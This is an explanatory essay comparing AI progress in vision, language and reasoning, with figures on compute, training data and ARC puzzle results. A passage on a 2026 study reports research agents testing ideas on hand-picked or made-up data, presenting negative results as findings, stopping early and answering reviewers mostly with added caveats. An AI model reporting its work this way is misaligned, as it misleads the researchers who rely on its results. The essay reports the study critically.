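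GPT-3 needed more than half a million times as much computation as AlexNet. This ratio exaggerates the difference between vision and language, because AlexNet could only label photographs, while GPT-3 could write about nearly anything.

Once a good language model existed, teaching it to reason took surprisingly little computation at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without examples of good reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek reported about 101,000 hours of processor time for this stage, compared with 2.8 million for the base model. That figure covers only the first large improvement in reasoning, and companies have since used far more computation for this stage. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had scaled up reinforcement learning to use roughly as much computation as the earlier training.

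The networks needed more extra data, compared with a person, for language than for vision. GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by her early teens, and DeepSeek's base model on over 100,000 times as many. A four-year-old has been awake for about 63 million seconds, assuming 12 hours a day. If she gets one new view per second, she has seen some 50 times as many images as AlexNet was trained on, though almost nobody labelled them for her and many were nearly the same. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2021, used 400 million captioned pictures, only about six times as many images as the child has seen. Models may therefore lag in perception partly because, relative to a person, they have had less training in vision than in language, and because a child can also pick things up and walk around them.

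Whether models learn reasoning tasks as efficiently as people depends on which examples are counted. An ARC puzzle gives a person and a model the same two or three examples, and Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn a new game. But under Chollet's definition of intelligence, everything the system learned beforehand also counts, and by that standard the models remain far less efficient than people. Sutskever makes the same criticism of how they generalise.

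### Why the order is weak evidence of difficulty

Even if reasoning came after vision and language, it could still be the easiest or the hardest of the three to replicate, because several things besides difficulty affected the order.

One possible reason models progressed so quickly on reasoning is that people had already written much of their reasoning down. Almost nobody writes down how they count the eggs in a tray, because they don't notice themselves doing it. Text on the internet therefore contains the steps of human reasoning but usually only the results of human vision, so models could have progressed quickly on reasoning even if it is no simpler than vision.

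However, some abstract reasoning can emerge without any human text. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. CompressARC, which won a 2025 ARC Prize award, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data and solves 20 to 34% of the first ARC set. Both systems work in closed settings with exact rules, and neither could handle a legal case.

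Mathematics and programming also benefited from automatic checking. But a program can also draw a picture with exactly 17 circles and check whether a model counts 17, so lack of feedback can't fully explain why models count badly. Perhaps developers have not tried hard enough, or practice on artificial pictures doesn't transfer to real ones. Su and colleagues say that only a training experiment would show whether more data can close the gaps they found.

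Abstract reasoning and programming have certainly received more effort than basic perception. The 2025 ARC competition attracted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the leading companies now report ARC scores when they release a model. Software is also a huge market, whereas nobody has offered a large prize for a simple visual task such as counting eggs. If the companies put as much effort into basic perception as they put into programming, the remaining gap might close quickly, and vision would then look easy in hindsight.

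The reasoning models were built on top of language models, so their success doesn't show how hard it would be to produce reasoning alone. The few attempts to do without language have had mixed results. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, has only about 7 million connections and repeatedly revises its own answer. It learned from puzzles rather than text, and solved about 45% of the first ARC set but only about 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

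Mondorf and colleagues trained this design and another network, VARC, from scratch on their generated puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model got 7.4% of the answers right and VARC 17.6%, far below the 63.5% of the best language-based model. But Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with about a thousand times as many connections as the original Tiny Recursive Model, got 4.0%, and the larger Qwen3-32B got 10.5%. Learning language first is not enough to make a model good at these puzzles. It may still be the most practical approach, because the same model can then reason about many other things.

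Whether AI achieved reasoning before or after vision and language also depends on where the record starts and what counts as reasoning. Programs were proving theorems in logic in the 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 15 years before AlexNet. Reasoning came first if these programs count, but last if it must extend to unfamiliar situations.

### Open-ended research

Most of the high reasoning scores come from problems with a definite answer, but much human reasoning deals with problems that don't have one. A researcher, for example, must also decide what to test and when an answer is good enough. Erdil expected the abstract parts of AI research to be automated early.

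In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credit for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission. They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

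The agents did all the engineering without help. They also understood the questions and proposed ideas much like those of the original authors. Then they tested these ideas on small data sets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They stopped early, having spent less than half of the $3,000, although their papers did not meet their own standards.

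The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, almost all of the same failures appeared.

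Other teams have reported agents that beat human experts on research tasks with a score that a program can calculate, such as making a small language model train faster. The engineering is similar, so the contrast suggests that the agents lack judgement about open-ended questions. The study supports the view that feedback explains where machines do well, but Narayanan, one of its researchers, had already argued for that view and so was not a neutral observer.

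It is less clear whether the agents lacked abstract reasoning. Knowing when to abandon a plan and how to spend six days is a different skill from finding the rule in a Raven's matrix, though neuroscientists associate both with the prefrontal cortex. A model could match people at one but not the other, like the man without emotions whom Sutskever described.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, while the agents had six days, and no human newcomer attempted the same task in the same time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released what they can so that other experts can judge.

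Their method still seems better than counting how many AI-written papers a conference accepts. Developers can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, and reviewers are inconsistent even on human-written papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

The models in the study are no longer the strongest. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 as its first publicly released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product and does not show that the model can choose a research question well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models. If those models also do all the engineering but still produce papers that experts reject, the rapid progress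 on puzzles and mathematics will look more like a result of automatic marking than of a general ability to reason.
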